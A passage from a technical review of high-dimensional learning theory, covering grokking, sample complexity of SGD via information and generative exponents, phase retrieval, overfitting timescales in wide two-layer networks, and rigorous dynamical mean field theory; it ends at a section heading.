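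The network averages many neurons with activation h + εh²/2 and multiplies the result by an output scale. It needs about d²/(2ε) examples to learn the quadratic target with its initial features, but a number proportional to d can be enough if it learns features. When the number of examples is between these amounts, the network first fits a linear function to the training labels and the test loss rises, then falls once the weights align with the hidden direction. A larger output scale makes training lazier and the delay longer. A smaller ε also lengthens the delay, because the initial features then suit the target less well.

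The experiments used no weight decay (the ridge penalty of earlier sections), and the weights grew during training, so shrinking weights cannot explain grokking in general. Reducing the output scale also removed grokking in a network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Kumar and colleagues did not derive a sharp threshold for the number of examples, whereas Montanari and Wang did so for a different model.

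Weight decay can still cause the switch from lazy to rich training, as it does in the diagonal networks of Nishiyama and Imaizumi, where the delay is inversely proportional to the penalty λ. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

### Linear models close to a threshold

Grokking can occur even when a model's features are fixed. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) found it in logistic regression on two clusters in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*. One coordinate gives the label exactly, and the other d coordinates contain only noise. Let b be the weight on the informative coordinate, defined so that a larger b helps, and let S be the vector of weights on the noise. Test accuracy depends on the ratio b/|S|.

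During training, b grows roughly as the logarithm of time. If α is below 2, some S classifies every training example correctly from the noise alone, by Cover's result for random labels. S then grows along with b, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If α is above 2, no such S exists, |S| levels off, and test accuracy approaches 100%. But just above α = 2, |S| levels off only at a very large value, and b takes an extremely long time to outgrow it. In simulations with 40,000 examples, the delay between good training accuracy and good test accuracy increased steeply near α = 2.

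Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near the point where a model can just fit its training data. The GeLU neuron is a counterexample if we count its late fall in test loss as grokking. At α = 17.5 it has 5,000 weights for 87,500 labels and is far from fitting them all. Its delay does diverge at a critical α, but that is where a downhill direction appears, not where the neuron can just fit its data.

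Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, separate the two effects in one model. An input consists of a core feature εy, which reveals the label but is small, and d noise features z. The prediction is uv·εy + w·z, with trainable u, v and w, and the loss is the squared error. Let θ = εuv be the share of the label that the core feature explains. The noise weights w adjust quickly and fit a fraction 1/α of whatever the core leaves unexplained. If α is above one, u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, this leaves

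dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − 1/α) θ(1 − θ)

When θ starts small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ε, so a weak core feature causes a long delay. Memorisation slows the growth further through the factor 1 − 1/α, which is 0.1 for 400 examples and 360 noise features.

Close to α = 1, some noise weights relax very slowly, which causes a second delay. Test accuracy can then remain low even after θ has almost reached one. Weight decay is not necessary for grokking in this model, and too much of it makes the core useless.

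The equation for θ resembles the one for the growth of the overlap in the GeLU neuron. In both models the signal grows in proportion to its current size, and fitting the noise first weakens that growth. In Gning and Dohmatob's model the signal grows slowly because a feature that the model already has has a small amplitude ε, whereas the GeLU neuron is slow because it has to find one direction among d.

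### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Gning and Dohmatob emphasise that similar learning curves can have different causes. Telling them apart requires measuring more than the losses, and one option is the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In Montanari and Wang's account, the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue before the test loss falls, with an eigenvector that points partly along the hidden direction. In logistic regression the loss is convex, so there are no negative eigenvalues, and the delay comes from nearly flat directions.

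Measuring how much the features change during the early phase would help to identify lazy training. In Kumar and colleagues' account, the features hardly change until the test loss is about to fall. But in the GeLU neuron, the first ten steps already move the weights enough to raise the threshold from 4.35 to 5.85.

Reducing the initial weights may not distinguish the two explanations. Under the lazy-to-rich account, it removes the delay, but under Montanari and Wang's account, it can also remove the memorising phase. If the activation is quadratic near zero and the weights start extremely small, the neuron starts to learn the hidden direction before it fits individual examples, as in the proof by Kovačević and colleagues.

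Varying the dimension d at fixed α would be more informative. If the growth of a chance overlap causes the delay, the delay should increase in proportion to log d. The delays that Gning and Dohmatob describe at fixed α > 1 should depend on ε and the starting value of θ, and should not grow with d in this way. A delay caused by weight decay should change with λ.

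## One pass or many passes over the data

One-pass SGD, also called online SGD, discards each example after a single step. Its theory is simpler than that of full-batch training and predicts that phase retrieval needs about d log d examples, which grows faster than d. Reusing the data can remove the log d factor, but not for every loss.

### Equations without memory

One step of size η on a fresh example with input x and label y changes the weights by −η ℓ'(y, h) x/√d. Since |x|²/d is one, the overlap m and the squared length C change by

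Δm = −η ℓ' h₀/d

ΔC = (−2η ℓ' h + η² ℓ'²)/d

The weights do not yet depend on x, so h and h₀ are jointly Gaussian with variances C and 1 and covariance m. The average changes are therefore functions of m and C alone. Over many steps the random parts average out, and with time τ counted as steps divided by d,

dm/dτ = −η⟨h₀ ℓ'⟩,  dC/dτ = −2η⟨h ℓ'⟩ + η²⟨ℓ'²⟩

These two ordinary differential equations replace the whole of DMFT. The formula for the output on a training example contains an integral over that example's earlier pulls. Here there are no earlier pulls, so no response function or memory kernel is needed.

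For networks with several neurons, the equations involve a small matrix of overlaps instead of m and C. In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) prove that over a fixed time τ the true overlaps deviate from the solution of these equations by about 1/√d. They also show that when labels are noisy, the η² term, which is absent from gradient flow on the expected loss, keeps the final test loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to η. Shrinking η as a power of d removes this excess but requires more examples. If η grows with d, the noise dominates and the overlaps stay at their initial values.

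With a single pass, training and test error coincide because the loss on each example is measured just before the step that uses it, when the example is still new data. Measuring the loss after the step would reveal a gap, because each step also shifts the output on the example it uses by −ηℓ'.

### The information exponent

For weights on the sphere, the expected loss often depends only on the overlap m and can be written φ(m). Ben Arous and colleagues define its information exponent k as the order of the first nonzero derivative of φ at m = 0. A larger k makes the expected loss flatter around a random start.

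Suppose the labels are f(h₀) and the model is a neuron with the same activation f. We can expand f in Hermite polynomials (h, h² − 1, h³ − 3h and so on), which are uncorrelated when h is a standard Gaussian. Under the squared loss, k is the degree of the first of these polynomials to appear in the expansion.

| Activation | Exponent k | Examples for one-pass SGD, up to logarithms if k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
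| h, h³, sigmoid, ReLU | 1 | d |
| h², \|h\| (phase retrieval) | 2 | d log d |
| h³ − 3h | 3 | d² |
| Hermite polynomial of degree k ≥ 3 | k | d^(k−1) |

Phase retrieval has exponent 2 because h² is 1 plus the second Hermite polynomial, with no linear term. The expected loss on the sphere, 1 − m², also gives exponent 2, since its first nonzero derivative at m = 0 is the second.

The counts in the table follow from a short heuristic argument. Near m = 0, the slope of φ is proportional to m^(k−1), so one step raises the overlap by about (ηc/d) m^(k−1) for some constant c. Starting from 1/√d, the number of steps until the overlap reaches a fixed size is then

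- about d/η for k = 1, because the overlap grows at constant speed
- (d ln d)/(2ηc) for k = 2, because it grows as exp(ηct/d)/√d after t steps
- about d^(k/2)/η for k ≥ 3, because growth is extremely slow at first

Each step uses one example, so at fixed η phase retrieval needs about d log d examples.

For k ≥ 3, η must shrink as d grows, because each step also moves the overlap by a random amount of order η/d. Over n steps, these random movements add up to order η√n/d. Keeping this sum below the initial overlap of 1/√d requires η to be at most about √(d/n). Substituting the largest such η into n = d^(k/2)/η gives n = d^(k−1). In 10,000 dimensions, learning h³ − 3h therefore takes 100 million examples, whereas learning h³ takes on the order of 10,000.

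The same noise limit for k = 2 would give d log² d, the number of examples Ben Arous and colleagues need to prove that one-pass SGD succeeds. They prove failure only when n is much smaller than d log d. The extra logarithm is probably an artefact, because exponential growth soon exceeds the noise. Tan and Vershynin independently proved that about d log d examples are enough for the version with absolute values.

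Finding the direction takes almost all of these examples. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size, strong recovery takes only on the order of d more examples, whatever the exponent. In simulations with d = 3,000, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both h² and h³ − 3h.

### The critical step size in phase retrieval

The factor in front of d log d depends on the step size, which cannot be too large. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, works this out for weights of unconstrained length. Let u = C − m² be the squared length of the part of the weights perpendicular to the signal, divided by d. For noiseless labels, the loss (h² − h₀²)² and zero overlap,

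du/dτ = 4ηu [2 − 6u + 4η(15u² − 6u + 3)]

The bracket's last term comes from the η² term in the equation for C. If η exceeds (√10 − 1)/24 ≈ 0.090, the bracket is positive for every u and the weights grow without limit. Below this critical value, if the initial length of the weights is not too large, it settles at a value with u between 1/3 and about 0.76.

Under the ordinary differential equations, an overlap that starts at zero stays at zero, so Rangriz multiplies the overlap by √d. The rescaled overlap follows a linear random process that grows on average at rate 12η(1 − u). Dividing ½ ln d by this rate gives the number of examples per dimension needed for weak recovery. This number is smallest at η ≈ 0.076, where it is about 1.2 ln d, or about 11 for d = 10,000.

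If the label noise has variance above 4 and the step size is close to critical, the drift reverses and pulls the overlap back to zero. For exponents of three or more, Rangriz finds that the drift always pulls the overlap toward zero once the length has settled, which is consistent with the much larger sample counts in those cases.

### A second step on the same batch

With the squared loss and a small initial output, the gradient is linear in the label, so one-pass SGD can detect the signal only through averages of the label times a function of the input. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, used DMFT to show that a second step on the same batch overcomes this limit.

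Take labels y = h₀³ − 3h₀ and a neuron with output aσ(h), where a is a fixed output weight. The first step changes the overlap in proportion to

⟨y σ'(h) h₀⟩ = ⟨σ'(h)⟩⟨y h₀⟩

This is zero, because ⟨h₀⁴⟩ = 3 and 3⟨h₀²⟩ = 3. But the step also shifts the output on each training example by ηa y σ'(h). This self-response slowed the second step of linear regression, but here it helps. In the second step, σ'(h) depends on the label, and expanding it in powers of y produces averages such as ⟨y³h₀⟩, which equals 324, so the overlap can start to grow. Dandi and colleagues call the first step hidden progress, because it makes the outputs informative while the overlap is still zero.

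In simulations of a ReLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with batches of 15,000 examples, training on a tanh target succeeded whether or not it reused the batch. With the target h₀³ − 3h₀, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap, while steps on fresh batches produced none despite using more data. With the fourth Hermite polynomial, neither method learned anything in the time simulated.

The theorem behind these results holds for any α > 0, given suitable activations, step sizes and weight penalties. It disproved a conjecture of Abbe and colleagues (2023) that reusing data could reduce the number of samples needed for exponent k only to about d^(k/2). Dandi and colleagues add that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass may have some of the effect of reusing data.

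### The generative exponent

If training can transform the labels, the relevant exponent is the smallest that any transformation can achieve. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) call this the generative exponent k* in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. It is also the lowest k for which the k-th Hermite polynomial of h₀, averaged over examples with the same label, is nonzero for some labels.

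For h₀³ − 3h₀, cubing the labels lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. A more extreme case is y = h₀ξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the labels turns the task into noisy phase retrieval, so k* is 2.

Damian and colleagues prove that when k* is above 2, efficient algorithms that see the data only through noisy averages need about d^(k*/2) examples, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound. An exhaustive search needs only a number proportional to d. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can cause large gaps of this kind even in seemingly favourable cases where the exponent is small.

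Transforming the labels does not help with phase retrieval. Because h₀ and −h₀ always have the same label, the generative exponent is 2, the same as the information exponent. For the same reason, the overlap stays at zero after a fixed number of steps on one batch, as in the single neuron of Montanari and Wang.

Fan and Wang reach the same classification from their DMFT of multi-pass SGD. When n is proportional to d, the generative exponent determines what multi-pass SGD can learn, whereas the equations for one-pass SGD yield the information exponent.

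### The learning rate decides which exponent applies

Reuse helps only if the first step moves the outputs far enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, analysed algorithms that take two steps on each example before discarding it. Let η₁ be the size of the first step, scaled so that η₁ = 1 shifts the output by an amount of order one. The i-th power of the label then enters the second step with a factor η₁^(i−1). If p_i is the information exponent of that power, the number of examples needed is, up to logarithms, the smallest of

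η₁^(−2(i−1)) d^max(p_i − 1, 1)

For h₀³ − 3h₀, the label has exponent 3 and its square has exponent 2, so the number of examples needed is the smaller of d² and d/η₁². The two are equal at η₁ = 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Below that value reuse brings no benefit. Above it, the number of examples needed falls as η₁ rises, reaching about d when η₁ is one. Tsiolis and colleagues obtained the same transition by first updating the neuron's output weight on the same example, instead of taking a second step on the neuron's weights. In a simulation with d = 50, the number of examples needed stayed flat as the learning rate rose to a threshold, then fell as predicted.

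They were partly motivated by the fact that the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow under squared loss still depend on the information exponent, even though it reuses every example throughout training. Small steps may explain this, but the analysis covers only a fixed number of steps per example. In gradient flow many tiny shifts accumulate, and according to DMFT their sum is of order one at any fixed training time. The guarantees may also be loose, since they are upper bounds on the data needed. Dandi and colleagues expect the benefit of reuse to carry over to gradient flow.

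### Many passes, with and without truncation

For phase retrieval, a benefit from reuse has to come from a number of passes that grows with d. Kovačević and colleagues studied full-batch training for this purpose, first with the correlation loss −y σ(h) and weights on the sphere. If σ(h) = h², the gradient of the averaged loss is −Aw, with

A = (2/n) Σ_μ y_μ x_μ x_μᵀ

This matrix does not depend on w, so gradient flow acts as a power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix until only the leading eigenvector remains. With unlimited data, A has eigenvalue 6 along w* and 2 in every other direction, so the flow recovers the signal.

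With limited data, the example with the largest label can dominate A. Its term alone gives A an eigenvalue of about 2y_max/α in the direction of its input. Among a million examples y_max is about 24, so this eigenvalue exceeds 6 when α is below 8. The flow then ends near that input, whose overlap with w* vanishes as d grows. Because y_max grows as log n, no fixed α prevents this as d grows. Kovačević and colleagues prove that the final overlap goes to zero whenever n is much smaller than d log d. In this case, the number of samples that full-batch training needs grows with d no more slowly than the number that one-pass SGD needs.

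They then truncated the activation, in both the labels and the model, so that it equals h² up to h² = M and levels off smoothly above that. The labels are now bounded, and at large enough α no single example can dominate. The matrix A varies with w, because examples with large outputs drop out of it. But for large M, only a small fraction of the examples can have outputs that large, whatever w is, so the two largest eigenvalues stay near 6 and 2 and the leading eigenvector stays close to w*. All stationary points other than the leading eigenvector are unstable, so a random start almost surely leads to a large overlap.

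The truncated activation still has information exponent 2, so the d log d lower bound for one-pass SGD applies to it. Full-batch training succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d, which establishes the separation. The lower bound covers only step sizes up to the largest that Ben Arous and colleagues treat as stable.

This argument gives no training time, and the final overlap reaches one only as M and α grow. For exact recovery at fixed α, Kovačević and colleagues used the squared loss and the tiny start described in the previous section. Each early step multiplies w by 1 + ηA. The signal component grows by a factor of about 1 + 6η per step and the others by at most about 1 + 2η, so the signal direction emerges after roughly (ln d)/(8η) steps. Growing from length d⁻¹⁵ to order one takes about 20 times as long, which is still proportional to log d. Close to w*, the truncation keeps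 the gradient pointing towards the solution, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Without truncation, the loss near the solution remains highly non-convex at finite α.

The separation concerns growth with d, and its constants are large. The theorems require n to be at least a constant times M⁴d, and for M = 8, M⁴ is 4,096, far more than log d at any realistic size. The simulations are more encouraging, since runs with M = 8 recovered the signal at α = 10. But at d = 10,000, the estimate for one-pass SGD with the plain square was only about 11 examples per dimension, so the practical difference may be small.

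### Why other losses have finite thresholds

The failure of the pure quadratic is consistent with the finite thresholds found for phase retrieval with other losses. Under the correlation loss, the update from each example is proportional to y h, which keeps growing as the weights turn towards that example's input. Under the squared loss, the update is proportional to h(y − h²), which vanishes once the example is fitted and changes sign when h² exceeds y. If weights on the sphere pointed along one input, its output would be √d, and its squared output would be d against a label of about 24. The squared loss would then be very large, so the weights cannot align with a single input.

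Extreme labels can still matter under the squared loss. With a very small initialisation, h² is negligible at first, so the early dynamics are the same as under the correlation loss. Without truncation, if n is well below d log d, a neuron would therefore first turn towards the inputs with the largest labels. The normalised loss of Bonnaire and colleagues and the GeLU neuron with Huber loss both avoid this, as truncation does, by bounding each example's curvature.

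## Wide two-layer networks: learning before overfitting

Extra neurons give a network more ways both to fit a rule and to memorise noise. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) used DMFT to calculate when each happens. A wide network learns the hidden direction long before it fits the label noise if its output weights start small, but learns only the linear part of the rule if they start large.

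### From one neuron to many

The network averages N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i σ(h_i),  h_i = w_i·x/√d

The width is N because m already stands for the overlap. Each w_i has fixed length √d, and the output weights a_i are free. Gradient flow trains both layers on the squared loss. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a function of h₀ plus noise of variance Δ. This function has a linear part, so w* is an easy direction in the sense of Montanari and Wang. Gradient flow therefore finds it from a random start without a delay of order log d.

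For a network of N neurons, DMFT involves a correlation function and a response function for every pair of neurons, which makes about N² coupled equations. If all output weights start at the same value a₀ and the w_i start at random, the neurons remain statistically alike. The only unknowns are then the overlap m(t), the output weight a(t), and the correlation and response of a neuron with itself and with another neuron. The width N appears in their equations only as a parameter.

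The analysis first takes n and d to infinity at fixed width N and fixed time, then lets N grow with α/N, the number of examples per first-layer weight, held constant. Times of order N grow with the width but remain finite as d goes to infinity, so DMFT covers them. If N went to infinity at a fixed time, training and test error would coincide, and the theory would not capture overfitting. Because d goes to infinity first, the results apply only to networks much narrower than the input dimension.

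Montanari and Urbani simplify the equations with a Gaussian approximation. The error on a training example is a random function of all the weights, because the input is random. They replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The test error for given weights stays the same, since it depends only on the mean and covariance. The training dynamics may change, but the equations now form a closed system for the correlation and response functions, so one can integrate them to long times without sampling an effective process.

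The covariance depends on the activation through c(q), the average of σ(h)σ(h') for two standard Gaussians with correlation q. In the main examples, the rule is the activation itself, so the labels are σ(h₀) plus noise. The test error, including the factor ½ of the loss, is then

E = ½[Δ + c(1) − 2a c(m) + a² c(q)] + (a²/2N)[c(1) − c(q)]

where q is the overlap between two different neurons. The last term comes from what is individual to each neuron, which mostly cancels in the average over N neurons. The network needs these individual parts to fit noise. As long as a is of order one they are too weak, and they become strong enough only when a is of order √N. A bound that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 leads to the same requirement.

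### Two pulls of different strength

A rough estimate gives the timescales. The signal turns each neuron at a speed of order (α/N)a. The noise also turns the neuron, but its effect is an average over n random vectors in d dimensions and is weaker than the signal's by a factor √(Δ/α). At fixed α/N, this factor is of order 1/√N.

For a₀ of order one, the signal therefore turns the neurons in a time of order one, while noise alone would need a time of order √N. Noise also makes the output weights grow at a speed of about √(Δα)/N. The network can't fit the noise until these weights reach about √(Δα), which takes a time of order N.

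The DMFT equations confirm these orders of magnitude:

| | Small start, a₀ of order 1 | Large start, a₀ of order √N |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the linear part of the rule | order 1 | order 1/N |
| Time to learn the rest | order 1 | not learned |
| Time to fit the noise | order N | order 1, or N if a₀ is below a threshold |

### Labels that are pure noise

Montanari and Urbani first removed the signal and fixed the output weights at a = γ√N. When there are fewer examples than first-layer weights, gradient flow fits all the labels if γ is above a threshold γ* and stalls at a positive training error if γ is below γ*. The threshold is proportional to √Δ and increases with α/N.

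They then trained the output weights too, starting at a₀ = 1. At times of order √N, the neurons turn through large angles, and each one obeys the equations of a spherical spin glass similar to the model of Cugliandolo and Kurchan. The training error nevertheless stays at Δ/2, as if the network's output were zero. The error falls only at times of order N, when a becomes comparable to √N.

During this last stage, the neurons adjust much faster than the output weights grow, so at each moment the training error is close to the value it would reach if the output weights stayed fixed from then on. The output weights therefore stop growing near γ*√N, the smallest size at which gradient flow can fit the noise. Numerical solutions support this, but it is not known whether the match is exact.

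The theory describes full-batch gradient flow on the Gaussian model, but its predictions also agreed well with SGD on actual two-layer networks, for Δ = 0.36 and c(q) = 0.9q + q³/6. When Montanari and Urbani plotted a/√N against t/N, the curves for different widths nearly coincided.

### Learning, then unlearning

With a signal and a small start, the noise has almost no effect at times of order one, and DMFT reduces to two equations without memory:

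dm/dt = (α/N) a (1 − m²)[c'(m) − a m c'(m²)]

da/dt = (α/N)[c(m) − a c(m²)]

Starting from a₀ > 0 and m = 0, both m and a approach one if c'(0) is positive. The training and test errors fall together to Δ/2, the lowest possible value. For example, with c(q) = 0.9q + q²/2 (corresponding to the activation 0.95h + (h² − 1)/2), Δ = 0.09 and a₀ = 1, the test error of a very wide network falls from 0.745 to 0.045.

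At finite width, the noise adds a term proportional to t/N to the output weight, so this description fails at times of order N. The output weights then grow towards √N and the training error goes to zero. Meanwhile, the overlap m falls from near one to order 1/√N. The product a·m stays of order one, which preserves the linear part of the rule but loses the rest. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The final test error is approximately

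½[Δ + (1 + γ²)(c(1) − c'(0))]

where γ is the final value of a/√N. In the example this is 0.295 + 0.25γ². At α/N = 0.3, γ is below one, so the test error ends between 0.295 and 0.545, at least six times its minimum. The GeLU neuron, whose direction was hard, went through the opposite sequence.

Montanari and Urbani also ran SGD on actual networks with a signal, using d = 200, α/N = 0.3, Δ = 0.09 and the cubic c(q) from the pure-noise runs. The theory captured their behaviour well. The numerical solutions did not extend far enough to show how abruptly the output weights grow at the end.

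For smooth, bounded activations, it can be proved without the Gaussian approximation that the generalisation gap is at most of order (a₀ + a₁t)²/√N, where a₁ does not depend on N. Overfitting therefore cannot start before a time of order N^(1/4). This bound is much earlier than the predicted time of order N, but it confirms that overfitting starts later in wider networks.

### Large initial output weights

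Now let a₀ = γ₀√N. The output weights are then so large that moving each neuron by a fraction 1/√N of its length is enough to learn the linear part of the rule. With γ₀ = 1 in the same example, the test error drops from 1.445 to 0.545 in a time of order 1/N.

At times of order one, the neurons turn through large angles, but in directions perpendicular to w*. They fit the noise together with the nonlinear part of the rule, which acts as additional noise. At α/N = 0.3, the training error goes to zero while the test error stays at 0.545, so no stopping time gives a lower test error. If γ₀ is too small for the network to fit the labels, the training error stalls until a grows at times of order N. The test error then rises.

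If γ₀ stays fixed as N grows, reducing it lowers the plateau only to 0.295. Reaching 0.045 requires output weights that do not grow as √N.

With a large initialization, a finite network can reach a lower test error than an infinitely wide one. For α/N = 0.3 and Δ = 0.36, the final test error was below its infinite-width value by roughly 1/√N whenever c(q) had a quadratic term. An overlap of order 1/√N is apparently enough for a network of moderate width to learn some of the quadratic part.

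### When to stop

With a small initialization, the best time to stop training is after the network has learned the direction and before *a* has grown. In a wide network, the test error is nearly flat between these two times, so the exact stopping time matters little. Linear regression has no such gap because its directions start to overfit at different times.

Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later. However, they keep α/N fixed in their comparison, so a network twice as wide also has twice as many examples. By the rough estimate above, learning takes a time of order N/α and fitting the noise takes a time of order N. Fitting the noise therefore takes longer by a factor of order α, whatever the width. This suggests that the gap between the two times comes more from the additional data than from the additional neurons.

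### Phase retrieval with many neurons

Extra neurons can also remove the traps that stop a single neuron. Suppose every neuron squares its input and the output weights stay at one. The network's output is then xᵀAx/d, where

A = (1/N) Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ

and the labels h₀² correspond to A* = w*w*ᵀ. The squared loss is convex in A, although it is not convex in the weights. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018) had shown that local search finds a global minimum if the width is at least √(2n). Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, proved that gradient flow from a random start reaches zero training loss if N is at least d. They also asked when zero training loss implies that the network has found w*.

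Determining A* takes fewer examples than the d(d+1)/2 free entries of a symmetric matrix, because A has no negative eigenvalues and A* has only one nonzero eigenvalue. A − A* therefore has at most one negative eigenvalue. If a wrong A fits all the labels, then xᵀ(A − A*)x is zero for every training input x, so all the inputs, after some changes of sign, lie on the surface of a single elliptical cone. This is impossible if one of them falls strictly inside the cone that the others span, which becomes likely once there are enough inputs.

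The threshold is α = 2. Below it, a wrong solution exists with probability approaching one as d grows. Above it, the probability that A* is the only solution stays above zero, but the theorem does not show that it approaches one. If N* neurons generate the labels, counting free parameters suggests a threshold of N* + 1. Extrapolated simulations in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions agreed with the finite-d version of this count.

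A single neuron requires an α of about 7. Overparametrisation reduces this by a factor of three or more, though not to the 1.13 of approximate message passing. However, the network has at least d² weights instead of d, and it converges slowly. Even with unlimited data, the test loss falls only as 1/t² when N* is below d, because the superfluous eigenvalues of A shrink more slowly as they approach zero.

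### Width proportional to dimension

The limit that takes d to infinity before N cannot describe networks with N close to d. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) therefore lets both widths grow with the dimension, as N = κd and N* = κ*d. It takes n proportional to d², so α grows with d. It also subtracts the mean from the matrices x_μ x_μᵀ and replaces the results with symmetric Gaussian matrices of the same covariance.

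With a ridge penalty λ, their effective equation for the d × N weight matrix W is

dW/dt = 2 [∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) (G(s) + Z* − Z(s)) ds] W − 2λW

where Z = WWᵀ, and Z* is the matrix that generates the labels. G is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. Its variance is proportional to the current squared error of Z plus half the label-noise variance, divided by n/d². R contains both the immediate response and the memory. Unlike the equation for a single neuron, this one still involves the whole weight matrix, and Martin and colleagues believe that no finite set of functions could replace it.

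For long times, they assume that the memory is short and that G settles to a constant. Training then ends at the matrix obtained by adding Gaussian noise to Z*, subtracting a constant from all eigenvalues and keeping the N largest positive ones. The noise strength and the subtracted constant follow from equations for a few scalars.

These equations give the number of examples needed to recover Z* from noiseless labels when the penalty is very small. For κ* = 0.3, a network of matching width needs 0.255d² examples. Wider networks need more, up to 0.327d² at κ ≈ 0.54, and beyond that width extra neurons make no difference. Overparametrisation helped in phase retrieval by removing traps. Here there may be none to remove, since a separate analysis with thermal noise suggests that gradient flow reaches a global minimum at any width.

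Without a penalty, the final error depends strongly on the size of the initial weights when data are scarce. Martin and colleagues conjecture from simulations that recovery without a penalty needs more examples, about 0.378d² for κ* = 0.3 and κ = 1. With noisy labels and a weak penalty, the final error can peak, as in linear regression, near the largest number of examples the network can fit exactly.

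In simulations with noisy labels, the error fell and then rose during training, but learning and overfitting happened on the same timescale. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference from Montanari and Urbani's result mainly to the activation, whose information exponent is two. The rank of Z* and the order of the limits also differ, and no experiment has separated the effects of these three differences. Whatever the cause, width alone does not guarantee that a network learns before it overfits.

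The derivation is not rigorous, because it relies on a path integral, the Gaussian replacement and the assumption about long times. For narrow networks, the average sensitivity of the final state to small perturbations grows as log d, so the state might be unstable in infinite dimension. The predictions agreed closely with simulations at d = 100 for both narrow and wide networks, but such slow growth would be hard to detect at that size. The theory also does not reproduce the threshold n = 2d when κ* goes to zero, so a single hidden direction seems to need its own treatment.

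### The role of two layers and Gaussian inputs

The separation of timescales relies on the output weights alone limiting how much noise the network can fit, which is the case in two-layer networks with first-layer weights of fixed length. A deeper network can increase the scale of its output in several layers, and these equations do not predict how fast it would do so. The convexity of quadratic networks also depends on having a single hidden layer. If a second layer squared its inputs too, the output would be of fourth degree in x and no longer linear in A.

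Convergence to zero training loss does not require Gaussian inputs, because the argument uses only convexity in A. The thresholds 2d and 0.255d², Montanari and Urbani's equations, and their proof that overfitting cannot start early all assume Gaussian inputs. The inputs in their model vary equally in all directions, so the noise affects training equally in each. If the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network might fit noise at different times in different directions, and overfitting might not have a single timescale.

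## How far the equations hold: proofs, training time and inputs

Most of the training curves so far come from equations that physicists derived without proof. The equations assume inputs whose components are independent Gaussians of equal variance. Since 2021, mathematicians have proved them for a wide range of algorithms. The proofs hold for a training time that stays fixed as the dimension grows, and they allow some departures from Gaussian inputs, but not strongly uneven inputs.

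### The form of the theorems

All the theorems hold for a fixed training time T as n and d go to infinity at constant α. Each weight traces a path from time 0 to T, and the distribution of these d paths converges to the distribution of solutions of the effective equation. The distribution of the paths of the n training outputs converges in the same way. The overlap, the correlation function and the training loss are averages over these paths, so they converge too.

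Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, proved this for flows of the form

dw/dt = −Λ(t) w − (1/α) Xᵀ ℓ_t(Xw; z)

where the rows of X are the inputs divided by √d, z is label noise and Λ(t) contains any weight penalty. The function ℓ_t takes the place of the loss derivative, but it may change during training and need not come from a loss at all. The weights may also form a fixed number of vectors, so the theorem includes small two-layer networks. Both ℓ_t and its derivative must be Lipschitz, which means that they change at a bounded rate. The quartic loss of phase retrieval fails this condition, because its pull h(h² − h₀²) grows as the cube of the output.

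The proof first replaces gradient flow with short discrete steps. A change of variables turns these into steps of an approximate message passing algorithm, whose high-dimensional behaviour mathematicians had already worked out. The hard part is taking the step length to zero. Earlier proofs for spin glasses relied on thermal noise, which gradient flow lacks.

This link to message passing also explains why physicists had found Langevin training less accurate than Bayes-optimal message passing. Any method that only multiplies by X and Xᵀ amounts to some message passing algorithm plus post-processing, and the Bayes-optimal version is the most accurate of these.

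### Conditioning on what descent has used

The known results on message passing rely on a technique called Gaussian conditioning. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) applies this technique directly to gradient descent, which shows where each term of the effective equation comes from.

The first gradient step uses the data only through the outputs h = Xw. Once we fix these outputs, X is still random in every direction perpendicular to w, and we can replace that part by an independent copy X̃. The gradient then splits in two:

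Xᵀℓ'(h) = w (h·ℓ'(h))/|w|² + (part of X̃ᵀℓ'(h) perpendicular to w)

The factor multiplying w converges to the damping λ̂ = α⟨ℓ''⟩. The second term is the noise ξ, a vector of nearly independent Gaussians with variance α⟨ℓ'²⟩.

If every step used fresh examples, the same calculation would apply at each step and there would be no memory terms. A single simulated run of this kind, with only 50 examples in 100 dimensions, matched the theory almost perfectly. With a fixed data set, the new weights partly point along vectors that X or Xᵀ has already multiplied. Those products are no longer random, and they produce the memory terms. The rest of X remains Gaussian, as in Montanari and Wang's analysis of the Hessian.

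The theorem covers the Langevin algorithm, two common forms of momentum, and SGD with batches that hold a fixed fraction of the data. The loss derivative may grow polynomially, so the quartic loss is allowed. But the proof covers only discrete steps, so neither of the two theorems proves the continuous-time equations for the quartic loss.

### Thermal noise and the cavity argument

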